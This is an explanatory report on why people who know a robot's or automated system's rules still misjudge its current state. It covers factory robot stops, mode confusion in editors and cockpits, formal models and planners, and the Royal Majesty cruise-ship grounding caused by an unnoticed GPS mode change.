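# Humans misreading a robot's current state: why knowing a policy is not enough without knowing the state it is in

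## What a person must know to predict a robot

An industrial robot arm that is standing still may have no power, may have stopped because of a fault, may be paused, or may be waiting for the next part. It looks the same in each of these states, but only some of them make it safe to reach in. To predict what a robot will do next, a person has to know both how it behaves in each state and which state it is in now. Someone who wrote the robot's program knows exactly how it behaves, but can still get hurt by misjudging its current state.

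A table in Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Measures When Operting the Robot*, a page of the manufacturer's manual, separates five conditions of a stopped arm:

| Condition | What brings it about | Drive power | Entry allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary stop | Minor fault, or the temporary stop switch | On | No |
| Emergency stop | Major fault, emergency stop switch or safety door | Off | Yes |
| Waiting for an input signal | Other equipment has not yet sent its signal | On | No |
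| Playback completed | The program has run to its end | On | No |
| Waiting | A wait is in progress | On | No |

A worker who knows that the arm stopped because of a fault still does not know enough to predict what it will do, because a minor fault leaves the drive power on and a major one cuts it. Hyundai Robotics warns that accidents often happen when people approach an arm they think has stopped and it suddenly moves, though the company gives no figures. It tells workers to be ready for sudden movement even where it permits entry.

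*Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987), a report to the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, reprinted a list of ways a robot can stop. The list came from Sugimoto and Kawaguchi, who had analysed eighteen near-accidents with robots in Japan. The operator causes some of these stops and presumably remembers doing so, but a machine failure, a condition in the software or the end of a job can also stop the arm without anyone touching a control. Helander and Karwan thought the arm was especially confusing when it stopped as an ordinary step in its program. They wrote that even experienced operators find it hard to tell why a robot has stopped and when they can approach, but gave no measurements to support this judgement.

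### Policy, state and belief

A robot's *policy* is the rule that gives its action for each state it may take itself to be in. A welding arm's policy might include holding still in automatic mode until the part-present signal comes on, then starting the weld. The *world state* is the actual situation around the robot, such as whether a part is in the fixture or a worker's hand is in the way. The *internal state* is everything inside the robot that its policy acts on. It includes the *mode*, a named setting that changes how the robot behaves (waiting, stopped by a fault, automatic steering on), and the *robot's belief*, which is its estimate of the world state from sensing and memory, right or wrong. "Belief" does not imply thought here. In a simple arm, it may be one bit that records whether a light beam reaches a sensor.

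The policy has access to the world only through the robot's internal state. If dirt covers the sensor while a part lies in the fixture, the arm stays still until somebody wipes the dirt away, and then it starts. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US workplace safety regulator's technical manual, describes a similar accident in which a worker cleaned a sensor while the robot was in automatic mode, and the robot resumed its program and struck the worker.

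If π is the robot's policy and *s* is its internal state, its next action is π(*s*). A person predicts π̂(*ŝ*), where π̂ is their estimate of the policy and *ŝ* is their estimate of the state. A *policy error* is a mistake in π̂, about what the robot does in a given state. A *state error* is a mistake in *ŝ*, about which internal state the robot is in.

Roboticists use similar notation, but they can mean something different by "internal state". Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, divides the state of an interaction into a world part, a robot part and a human part. In her account, people do not know the robot's internal state and infer it from what the robot does. By "internal state" she mostly means the robot's goals and the parameters of its reward function, the score it acts to maximise. A current goal, such as which of two bottles an arm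 is reaching for, is also part of the internal state as this report uses the term, but fixed reward parameters belong more naturally to the policy.

### Whose mistake it is

A worker who thinks that an arm waiting for a part will stay still until someone presses a start button is making a policy error, which training can correct. Another worker may know that a waiting arm starts by itself, but mistake a waiting arm for one in emergency stop. This is a state error, and the worker cannot learn the arm's current state from more training on the rules.

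Neither mistake requires anything to be wrong with the robot. OSHA treats faults in the control system, such as software errors and electromagnetic interference, as a separate hazard. It also warns that a change in the process or the breakdown of a conveyor can produce unexpected reactions "even if everything is working as designed and validated". In an intermediate case, the robot follows its policy correctly but acts on wrong information, for instance because its sensor has missed a hand. Its movement is then wrong for the actual situation, but a person who knew what the sensor had registered would have predicted it correctly.

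Degani, a researcher who builds formal models of machine modes, once made a mistake that was almost purely about his car's state. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how he was driving in slow traffic on a rainy night and set his cruise control, which holds a car at a chosen speed, to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal, which overrides the cruise control without cancelling it, and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By his exit he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged, and the car had no indicator to show it. He took his foot off the pedal, meaning to coast down the ramp and into a slow turn. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into the intersection, which was empty.

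Andre and Degani argue that to anticipate a machine, a person needs a complete and accurate model of its states and transitions, and must be able to sense the events that trigger the transitions and keep track of the current state. In their analysis of the cruise control, the switches sit in the same position whether the system is merely on, with no speed set, or engaged and overridden by the pedal. When the driver lifts off the pedal, the car keeps slowing in the first case and surges in the second, so even a driver with a perfect model cannot tell from the controls which will happen.

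This assumes that the driver doesn't remember what came before, and someone who remembered it perfectly would not make the mistake. The evidence is also a single incident, told by the man it happened to. The point about the switches still holds, because it follows from the design of the interface and not from how often drivers forget.

### When people disagree about what the robot has registered

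A robot's beliefs are harder to follow than its modes, which have names and which a designer can list. Two people who agree on the policy and the world state can still expect different actions because they disagree about what the robot has perceived.

*Do You See What I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) gives a small example. Participants watched a video of a humanoid robot that answered questions about a ball by pointing at one of two baskets, while an eye tracker recorded whether they glanced at one of the robot's arms before it moved. In a warm-up trial, 22 people did so, and 20 of them looked at the correct arm, so most had evidently grasped that the robot points to where the ball is. An experimenter then drew a transparent shower curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other basket. Participants could see where the ball now was. Of the ten who glanced at an arm before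 it moved, four looked toward the arm for the old basket and six toward the arm for the new one. When the curtain was opaque, 11 of 13 looked toward the arm for the old basket.

Ten glances from thirty participants are too few to establish a rate, and guessing would also give a four-to-six split. Thellman and Ziemke interpret the split as uncertainty about what the robot could see. Either way, the difficulty was in judging the robot's belief, since participants could see both the rule and the ball's position. In a later article, *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, they argue more generally that most people who meet a robot do not understand its perceptual system well, and so cannot reliably judge what it has registered about the space they share with it.

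### Preparation

A wrong expectation about a robot matters mostly because people act on it before they see what the robot does. *Preparation* is what a person does in advance because of what they expect the robot to do, such as stepping out, reaching in or looking away. Degani's foot was off the pedal, and he had already planned his turn, before the car gave any sign of its state. The worker's hand is inside the cell before the arm moves. The movement reveals the state, but by then the person has lost some of the time and distance needed to get clear.

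Reaction times show roughly how far a robot can move before a person who has misread its state stops it. Helander and Karwan describe a 1984 Japanese experiment in which eleven people pressed a button to raise a robot arm and the arm came toward them instead. On average, they took 0.53 seconds to release the button and stop it. Allowing two standard deviations for slower reactions gives 1.42 seconds, in which an arm moving at 14 centimetres per second travels almost 20 centimetres. At 25 centimetres per second, Hyundai Robotics' limit for manual operation, it would travel about 35 centimetres. The people in the experiment already had a finger on the control that stopped the arm, but a worker who has concluded that the arm is inactive probably doesn't and may be looking elsewhere.

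Mistaking a live robot arm for a dead one can lead to the loss of a hand, while the opposite mistake only wastes some production time. Factories therefore try to control the robot's state so that workers don't have to guess it. Hyundai Robotics tells anyone who enters the guarded area to carry in the safety plug or the mode key, so that no colleague can switch the robot to automatic. Pedestrians and car drivers have no such control, and even in factories people take shortcuts. In one laboratory test, students judged a pause of three or four seconds long enough to reach under an arm safely.

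### From word processors to cockpits

*Mode confusion* is a state error in which a person thinks a machine is in one mode when it is in another. The idea developed around text editors. Larry Tesler, in *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste*, recalls that most interactive programs of the 1960s had modes, "which always tripped me up". In many editors, a letter key entered that letter in text mode but issued a command in command mode, so a user who typed a sentence in command mode triggered a series of commands. In 1981 he defined a mode as a lasting state of the interface that is not tied to any particular object and whose only role is to determine how the system interprets what the user does. His remedy was to design software without modes, but this is seldom possible for a machine that must be able to stop, wait and start again.

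In the same year, the psychologist Donald Norman included *mode errors* in his classification of slips, the everyday actions that people do not mean to perform. He put them among errors in forming the intention. In a mode error, the person competently carries out an action that suits a different situation from the one they are in.

Knowing an editor's commands well does not seem to keep people from losing track of its mode. In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992), twelve experienced users of vi, a text editor with separate modes for inserting text and moving around, and twelve newcomers used a cut-down version of the editor while a second computer kept interrupting them. The experts made more mode errors on average than the newcomers, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The newcomers had practised the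 commands beforehand, so both groups probably knew the editor's policy but lost track of its mode.

Feedback helped both groups. Turning the screen dark pink in insert mode reduced errors, and a pedal that users had to hold down to stay in that mode reduced them more. By one measure of errors, the switching method accounted for 15.6 per cent of the variation and the screen colour for 4.8 per cent. Sellen and colleagues concluded that people track a mode best when they have to maintain it themselves.

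Aircraft automation made the problem harder. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods (1995) applied the idea of mode error to airliner cockpits. They pointed out that a pilot who supervises automation has to know more about how the system works and also track which mode it is in. In vi, the user always makes the switch, but an autopilot or a robot can change mode by itself, based on its own logic and the conditions it senses.

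An *automation surprise* is an action by the automation that its user did not expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, also include failures to act, such as when an aircraft flies through its target altitude without levelling off. They credit the term to work they published with Charles Billings in 1997, and they collected questions that pilots ask when surprised, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Andre and Degani had some reason to call the term ill-defined. It is broader than mode confusion, because gaps in the pilot's understanding of how the automation works can also cause surprises. Those gaps are policy errors, so a count of automation surprises can include policy errors as well as state errors.

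According to Woods and Sarter, crews usually notice their mistake when the aircraft does something odd rather than from the displays, and by then there may be too little time to recover. Designers who heard about such cases tended to reply that the system had "performed as designed". That was often true, but it only addressed whether the system had malfunctioned, and the crew's problem was that they did not know what the system was doing.

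In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) blamed inadequate feedback rather than automation itself. If he is right, the remedy is a *state signal*, meaning a light, sound, movement, text or display that gives a person information about the robot's internal state. But signals can also lead to *overtrust*, relying on a robot or its signal more than its accuracy warrants.

Three claims need separate evidence: that people who know a robot's policy still mistake its state, that these mistakes lead people to prepare unsafely, and that telling people the state helps. Formal theory shows how people can know the policy but mistake the state, and laboratory experiments test whether they do by having them judge a machine's state unaided. Evidence for the second claim comes mainly from accident investigations, and from defect investigations, road studies and driver surveys involving partly automated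 cars. Experiments with state signals address the third. When a learned model runs the robot, even the robot's builders may be unable to determine which situation it is acting on, and so may be unable to tell people its state.

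## Theory: right about the policy, wrong about the state

A person rarely knows exactly what a robot has registered, so her forecast of its next action is an average over several possibilities. Suppose she gives each belief *b* that the robot might hold a weight w(*b*), with the weights adding up to 1. If the robot does hold that belief, she expects action *a* with probability π̂(*a* | *b*). Her forecast is then

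F(*a*) = Σ w(*b*) π̂(*a* | *b*),

where the sum runs over all the beliefs she considers. The robot actually holds one belief, *b*₀, and takes the action with probability π(*a* | *b*₀). Her error is

F(*a*) − π(*a* | *b*₀) = Σ w(*b*) (π̂(*a* | *b*) − π(*a* | *b*)) + Σ w(*b*) (π(*a* | *b*) − π(*a* | *b*₀)).

The equation is exact, since it only adds and subtracts the forecast she would have made with the right policy. The sum on the left is the policy term and the sum on the right is the state term. If she knows the policy perfectly, the policy term is zero for every action, but the state term is zero only if the beliefs she thinks the robot might hold lead, on average, to the same action as the belief it does hold. For example, a worker who cannot tell whether an arm is in emergency stop or has no power can still predict what it will do, because it stays still in both cases.

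The policy error and the state error can also cancel. For example, a worker might wrongly think that a waiting arm stays still until someone presses start, and also mistake an arm in emergency stop for a waiting one. He correctly predicts that the arm will stay still, because his policy error of +1 and his state error of −1 add up to zero. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that someone understands a robot.

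One could also split the error by measuring the policy error only at the robot's actual belief and calculating the state term with the person's own version of the policy. The two methods divide the error differently when she is wrong about both the policy and the state, but they agree whenever she is right about one. If the robot's mode also matters, *b* can stand for its whole internal state.

### A policy that acts on a belief

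The standard planning model for a robot that is uncertain about its surroundings is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In an ordinary Markov decision process, the designer lists the states of the world, the robot's actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The policy gives an action for each state. In a POMDP, the robot cannot observe the state directly. It receives observations that are more likely in some states than in others, and uses them to maintain a probability for every state. This set of probabilities is its belief, and the policy gives an action for each belief.

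Suppose a car starts with a 10 per cent probability that someone is standing at the kerb. Its camera software reports a person in 90 per cent of frames when someone is there and in 5 per cent when no one is. After one report, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or two thirds. After one frame without a report, it falls to about 1 per cent. If the policy is to yield when the probability is above 50 per cent, the car yields after the report and drives on without one, even if a person is standing at the kerb both times. Someone who has read the policy and can see the kerb still doesn't know whether the software reported a person in the last frame, which determines what the car does.

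### The pedestrian and the lamp

Now suppose the woman can choose whether to cross. The car always yields if it has detected her and never yields otherwise, and it detects her 95 per cent of the time. On a scale of how bad each outcome is for her, waiting for the car to pass scores 10, while stepping out scores 0 if the car yields and 1,000 if it doesn't. These figures are invented to illustrate the value of knowing the car's state.

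If she knows the policy but nothing about detection, she will probably assume that a car she can see has also detected her, and step out. Her expected loss is then 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, compared with 10 if she waits every time. With these losses, she should step out only if the chance that the car has missed her is below 1 per cent, and this car misses her 5 per cent of the time.

Her policy term is zero throughout. When the car has failed to detect her, she forecasts that it will yield with probability 1, but the true probability is 0, and the whole error is in the state term. Learning the detection rate would not remove this error. She would then forecast 0.95, which is too high by 0.95 when the car has failed to detect her and too low by 0.05 when it has. These errors average out to zero over many crossings, so her forecasts would be calibrated. She would still lose 10 each time, because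 she cannot tell the dangerous crossings from the safe ones.

A lamp that lights only when the car has detected her lets her tell them apart. She steps out when it is lit and waits when it is dark, and so pays 10 in only 5 per cent of crossings, or 0.5 on average. A real lamp might also light by mistake, for instance because the car has detected the man standing next to her. If it lights in a fraction *f* of missed detections and she relies on it, her expected cost is

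0.05 × (1,000*f* + 10(1 − *f*)) = 0.5 + 49.5*f*.

This reaches 10 when *f* is 9.5 / 49.5, or about 19 per cent. Above that, she does better by ignoring the lamp and waiting, so the lamp doesn't help her.

| What she goes by | What she does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The policy alone | Always steps out | 50 |
| The policy and the detection rate | Always waits | 10 |
| A lamp that lights only when the car has detected her | Steps out when it is lit | 0.5 |
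| A lamp that also lights in 10% of missed detections | Steps out when it is lit | 5.45 |
| A lamp that also lights in 30% of missed detections | Steps out when it is lit | 15.35 |

Calling the lamp "worth nothing" assumes that she knows how often it is wrong. If she keeps trusting it in the last row, whether it helps or harms her depends on what she would have done without it. Trusting the lamp lowers her loss from 50 to 15.35 if she would have stepped out in front of every car, but if she would have waited, it raises her loss from 10 to 15.35, and the lamp has led to overtrust.

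The opposite fault, in which the lamp stays dark although the car has detected her, does much less harm. She loses 10 each time by waiting needlessly, whereas each false light leaves her 990 worse off than a dark lamp would have. A designer who must trade one fault against the other should make the lamp err on the side of staying dark.

A lamp that signals only "automated driving on" is lit whether or not the car has detected her. It may help her work out which policy applies, if human drivers behave differently, but there is still a 5 per cent chance that the car has missed her. If she takes the lamp to mean that the car has seen her, her loss is back to 50. The later discussion of trials of messages to pedestrians considers whether people read such lamps that way.

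The lamp's value also depends on how reliably the car detects her. If it did so 99.9 per cent of the time, she could step out without a lamp at an expected loss of 1, and a perfect lamp would reduce that loss by only 0.99. The example also leaves out the car's movement. A real pedestrian can often see whether a car is slowing down, so a lamp matters most when she has to decide before that is visible.

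### Which states a person can tell apart

The lamp helps because it makes two situations look different. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) uses this idea to define what an operator knows, in epistemic logic, the formal logic of knowledge. An operator's "local state" is all the information available to her at a given moment. If it is the same in two situations, she cannot tell them apart, and she knows a fact only if it is true in every situation she cannot tell apart from the real one. By this standard, without the lamp, the pedestrian doesn't know that the car will yield, even if she knows its rule perfectly.

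Moses and Shamo require an operator's knowledge to be *sound*, meaning that what she thinks she knows is true, and *adequate*, meaning that she always knows when the system is in an unacceptable state. In one of their examples, a designer cuts costs by giving a cockpit only a "wheels up" indicator. The pilot may land only if the wheels are locked down, but the indicator is off both when they are locked down and when they are still moving, so her knowledge is inadequate. A faulty warning light for low brake fluid makes a driver's knowledge unsound, because he concludes from the unlit light that there is enough fluid. A detection lamp that sometimes lights for a pedestrian the car has missed also makes the driver's knowledge unsound. The "automated driving on" lamp is accurate, but it leaves the driver's knowledge inadequate because it omits information she needs.

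Under the standard definition of knowledge, anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them, which is unrealistic for people. Moses and Shamo therefore add a bounded kind of knowledge. The operator reads the display, draws a few automatic conclusions and then applies the rules from her training once, without making further deductions from the results. If people reason roughly this way, they can miss what a signal implies even when it contains all the necessary information. "The lamp is dark, so the car hasn't detected me, so it won't yield" takes two steps, and a pedestrian may need to learn to treat a dark lamp directly as a warning.

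### Formal definitions of mode confusion

Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, defined mode confusion as the pilot's mental model being in the wrong mode. The mental model is the picture of the machine's behaviour that the pilot uses to deal with it. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, surveyed the research, found that nobody had defined the term rigorously, and proposed a definition for safety-critical machines that a person and an automatic controller operate together.

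They describe a machine by what it can do and what it can refuse to do. They call each entry in this description a *failure*, a technical term for a sequence of events so far paired with a set of events the machine may then refuse. They describe the user's mental model in the same way. Because users can only compare their expectations with what they perceive, they filter both descriptions through a model of the user's senses. An *automation surprise* occurs if and only if the perceived machine can do something the mental model rules out, or can refuse something the mental model requires. A *mode confusion* is the same mismatch when both descriptions include only what matters for safety.

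On this account, a mode is a set of possible future behaviours, and two modes differ only if the machine may later act differently in a way that matters for safety. Not everyone treats modes as simplified states. In *The States and Modes debate*, a May post to a system safety mailing list, Chambers (2026) complained that the engineering body INCOSE insists that states and modes are different without rigorously defining the difference.

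Bredereke and Lankenau's definition takes in more than state errors, as their list of four causes makes clear:

- The user has wrong knowledge of the machine, which is a policy error.
- The user has simplified that knowledge wrongly and left out something relevant to safety. This will usually be a policy error too.
- The user has not perceived an event, or has perceived it without taking it in. This produces a state error.
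- The user has handled a correct mental model incorrectly, for example by forgetting the current mode and resuming from the wrong one. That is a state error, though the same heading covers applying a transition that isn't in the model.

Oddly, the definition also implies that users who expect nothing in particular cannot be confused, because nothing can surprise them. Bredereke and Lankenau accept this, reasoning that if users know that they don't know what the machine will do, it may do anything they consider possible. Other researchers required the machine and the mental model to be equivalent, which Bredereke and Lankenau consider stronger than necessary. But under their definition, the pedestrian who knows that the car may or may not have detected her is not confused, even though she still loses 10 at every crossing. Moses and Shamo's requirement of adequacy fits her problem better, because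 it requires that she be able to recognise the dangerous case.

Degani, whose cruise control surprised him on the exit ramp, worked on the same problem with Michael Heymann. They model the machine and the user's mental model separately, then combine the two and search for three kinds of mismatch. In an "error" state, the user has the wrong mode in mind. In a "blocking" state, the machine can make a mode change that is missing from the user's model. In an "augmenting" state, the user's model includes a mode change that the machine cannot make. Only the first is a state error. The other two are gaps in the user's knowledge of the rules, though either can lead to a state error later.

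### Finding confusable modes by model checking

A model checker is a program that checks every state a system can reach and reports any path to a forbidden one. *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (Rushby, 2002) proposes describing both the machine and the operator's mental model as finite state machines, and using a model checker to search for sequences of events that make the two diverge.

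A robot arm with two modes is enough to show the method. In *held* mode the arm stays still when a part arrives, and in *waiting* mode it moves. A button switches between the modes, and until a part arrives the arm looks the same in both. The worker knows all of this, but a colleague can press the button while the worker is looking elsewhere. The checker starts with the arm held and the worker thinking it is held. It then applies every possible event, seen and unseen, until no new combination turns up:

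| Arm's mode | Mode the worker has in mind | What the arm does when a part arrives | What the worker expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Held | Stays still | Stays still |
| Waiting | Waiting | Moves | Moves |
| Held | Waiting | Stays still | Moves |
| Waiting | Held | Moves | Stays still |

The last row is the dangerous one, and the shortest path to it is a single press that the worker doesn't see. The arm then moves when a part arrives. This can happen even though the worker's model matches the real arm in every mode and every transition. A lamp showing the mode would close this path, as long as the worker looks at it before reaching in.

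The mistake happens at the press but surprises the user only when the part arrives. Bredereke and Lankenau give a similar example, in which a user's mental model lacks one of a machine's four modes. The model stops matching the machine at the second input, and the user can't notice the mismatch before the fourth. Anything the user prepares in between is based on the wrong mode.

They tried their method on Rolland, an electric wheelchair at the University of Bremen that a user steers with a joystick while software brakes or steers around obstacles. They found the first problem while writing down what the user can perceive. On a curve, the back of the chair swings out and may come close to something behind the user's head. The software then takes over, but the user sees no reason for it to do so and still thinks the joystick controls the chair. This is a state error, and they suggested a light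 to show when the avoidance software is active.

The model checker found that problem again, along with two that Bredereke and Lankenau had not expected. One arose because the user's senses work at different speeds. A user feels the joystick at once but the chair's response only later, and may give a second command before noticing the effect of the first. The researchers did not consider this serious at 6 kilometres per hour. In the other, the user was wrong about the policy, believing that the steering always returned to straight when the chair stood still. After the researchers corrected the models, the checker searched about 100,000 states and found no further confusions.

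The correction for hidden obstacles changed the modelled user so that he knew his vision was limited. He then expected the chair to brake occasionally for no visible reason, so the formal surprise disappeared, but he still had no idea when it would brake. The light would have shown him when, but the definition does not count this as an added benefit.

The result also holds for only one person, Lankenau himself, who had driven the chair a great deal and could write his mental model directly in the formal language. Engineers can model a machine because they are designing it. Wang and Pinto (2023) point out in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that models of people are considerably harder to build, because they must account for behaviour and psychology that resist formal description. Mental models also change as people learn and forget.

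Rushby answered part of this worry by arguing, in a passage that Bredereke and Lankenau quote, that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately". If so, it matters less whose model one checks. But this argument is about whether people can learn the rules. The worker with the two-mode arm has learned them perfectly, and the checker cannot determine how often his colleague will press the button without his noticing.

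### Planners that decide when to speak

While a model checker looks for confusions in the design, a planner can estimate what a particular person has in mind during a task and decide whether the robot should say something. *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) does this with CommPlan, which treats speaking as one more action with a penalty. In the test, a person made sandwiches while a robot arm poured juice in the same small kitchen, and the two could not use the same work station at once. The planner is a POMDP whose hidden part is the person's current goal, the station she is heading for.

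The robot could announce its next action, ask the person where she was going, or ask her to make the next sandwich at a particular station. Each message carried a penalty, which was 15 if the robot had only just spoken and fell to 1 over the next three seconds. The planner weighed this penalty against the expected benefit to the team and decided again every 0.3 seconds.

Fifteen people worked with three versions of the robot. The team's average score was −236 with CommPlan, −292 with a silent robot, and −312 with a robot that followed hand-written rules about when to speak. CommPlan's advantage over each of the others was statistically significant. It sent only about one more message per task than the robot with hand-written rules (5.4 against 4.4), so its advantage over that robot probably came more from the content and timing of its messages than from their number. The task took an average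 of 88 seconds with CommPlan, against 95 and 99 with the other two, but the differences in time and in participants' opinions of the robots were not significant.

The score covers speed and collisions, and Unhelkar and colleagues did not ask people to predict the robot, so the improvement may have come from the robot's requests rather than a better grasp of its state. They also tested only one set of hand-written rules, and better rules might have narrowed the gap. The planner also needs a lot of information about people. Its model of how they move around the kitchen came from recordings of three people. The developers set the effects of the robot's messages by hand and assumed that everyone had a 90 per cent chance of answering a question.

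A group at LAAS-CNRS, a robotics laboratory in Toulouse, has focused on what people get wrong. The planner in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022) keeps a separate estimate of the person's beliefs. It distinguishes facts that anyone present can see from facts that people learn only by watching an action or hearing about it. If a robot puts sugar in a man's coffee and pushes the cup towards him while he is looking away, he will see when he looks back that the cup has moved, but not that the coffee is sweet.

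The next version of the planner, in Favier, Shekhar and Alami's *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* (2023), uses this to decide when the robot should speak. A person and a robot are cooking pasta, and while the person fetches the packet from another room, the robot turns on the stove, salts the water and perhaps cleans the counter. When she comes back, she can see that the stove is on, but she can't see the salt and may add more. The planner compares what she would do given her estimated beliefs with what she would do if she knew the facts. If the two differ, it searches for the fewest facts that would remove the difference, so the robot tells her about the salt but not the counter. The planner can also have the robot wait to add the salt until she is back in the kitchen and can see it happen, which makes the message unnecessary.

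The tests of these planners were computations without human participants. In 2022 the new planner found a valid plan for every problem, while its predecessor did so for 21.8 per cent. This mainly confirms that the predecessor was wrong to assume that everyone learns of every action at once, since seven eighths of the problems began with a person who held a false belief. The 2023 test is more informative about how much a robot needs to communicate. More than 87.5 per cent of its 1,536 problems involved a false belief, but only 72.6 per cent of the plans included a message. Allowing the robot to delay actions lowered that share to 68.1 per cent.

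Both versions assume that people are always certain. In them, a person who was out of the kitchen believes that nothing has changed there, though she might well suspect that the robot has changed something. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) drops this assumption. Its planner tracks every situation the person considers possible and, when she returns, removes those she can rule out.

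In the main example, a person and a robot must sort cubes from two tables into separate boxes. While the person is at the other table getting a white cube, the robot puts the red cube in one of two opaque boxes. When she comes back, she can see that the red cube is gone and the robot's hand is empty, but not which box is still free. The robot can tell her or wait for her to ask. If there is also a yellow cube to put away, the robot can leave it until she is watching, then show her the right box by using that box.

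Shekhar and colleagues assume that the person has an accurate model of the robot's actions and task and can be wrong only about beliefs. This assumption sets the policy term in the opening equation to zero, so the planner has to deal only with the state term. Even so, planning time grows quickly. With three cubes and opaque boxes, it rose from about 16 minutes to about three and a half hours when the number of actions the robot could take unseen increased from two to four. The researchers had tested an earlier planner with users, but had not yet tested the new planner's reasoning about beliefs with them.

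The Toulouse planners assume that people are cooperative, notice everything visible in the room and immediately believe what the robot tells them. They also assume that the robot's own beliefs are correct, and CommPlan likewise gives both partners a full view of the task. So none of them covers a car that has missed a pedestrian, which cannot warn her because nothing in its internal state represents her. The detection lamp avoids this problem because it is off by default, but an unlit lamp warns her only if she knows that the car has one and that it lights up when the car detects her.

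## Accident investigations: ships, aircraft, factory robots and driverless cars

A model checker can find a sequence of events in which a person loses track of a machine's state, but it can't determine whether this has ever happened, as accident investigators sometimes can. The most complete record comes from a ship whose officers survived to testify and whose instruments logged the whole voyage.

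### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Its officers thought it was about 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

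The ship's autopilot had a navigation mode that followed a programmed track. It compared the ship's position with the track and steered to correct for wind, current and sea. The position came from a GPS receiver, which calculated it from satellite signals. The navigator tested the equipment before the ship left Bermuda at noon on 9 June and found it in "perfect" condition. He may well have been right, because the trouble began about 52 minutes after departure.

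The cable between the receiver and its antenna ran openly across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over or kick it. It came loose at the antenna and cut off the satellite signal, briefly at 12:52 and then from about 13:11 for the rest of the voyage. The NTSB could not determine what had loosened it.

Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its speed and its heading. The estimate gets worse as wind and current push the ship sideways. The receiver signalled the change by chirping for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and by showing the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a screen about three inches high. It also marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid. It had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

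None of this reached the officers at the main console. The receiver was in the chart room behind them, and the autopilot was not programmed to check for the invalid mark. The autopilot's maker, STN Atlas, expected a failed receiver to send blank fields or a position that stopped changing. The receiver's maker, Raytheon, assumed that any device using the data would check the mark. The autopilot therefore treated the dead-reckoned positions as satellite positions, and the console looked the same as before.

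As another safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same speed and heading instruments. The two calculated positions drifted away from the true position together, so the alarm never sounded.

An east-northeast wind averaging about 16 knots pushed the ship steadily west-southwest. The NTSB estimated that the current from such a wind could carry the ship about 8 miles in a day, and the wind also pushed directly on its tall superstructure. By the time the ship grounded, more than 34 hours after leaving Bermuda, the error had reached 17 miles.

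The autopilot followed its rule the whole time, steering to keep the position it received on the programmed track, and that position stayed on the track until shortly before the grounding. In the notation used earlier, the policy π was the same as on any other voyage, but the internal state *s* contained a false position from a receiver in a different mode.

The officers could see that position on the radar display, so they knew which position the autopilot was using. But they were mistaken about the mode of the receiver that supplied it, so they accepted it as the ship's true position. A display can accurately show a machine's estimate and still mislead people who don't know how the machine arrived at it.

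### Thirty-four hours of missed chances

The captain required his officers to plot the ship's position on a chart every hour. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the console. The screen they read them from also showed "DR" and "SOL". All the watch officers testified that they had not seen these letters on the voyage, though they had seen them before and knew what they meant. The crew noticed the letters immediately after the grounding.

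The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio stations on land. It gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The second officer, who was on watch that evening, said he used it only as a backup if the GPS failed. Two other officers said they had compared the two systems during the voyage, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had made a deliberate comparison. The depth alarm was normally set to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbours. At the normal setting, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

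The most misleading clue came at about 18:45, when the chief officer was expecting the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes and a radar target appeared at about the right time, bearing and distance. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he saw no need to, because the console showed the ship on its track.

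The second officer took over at 20:00. The lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, which were on the island of Nantucket and not normally visible from the shipping lanes. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy, but when the master asked, he said he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The ship grounded at 22:25.

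The second officer was sure of the ship's position, so he gave little weight to anything that contradicted it. He also kept the radar on its 6-mile range. Just before the grounding, the master ran to the bridge, turned on the other radar, on its 12-mile range, and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away.

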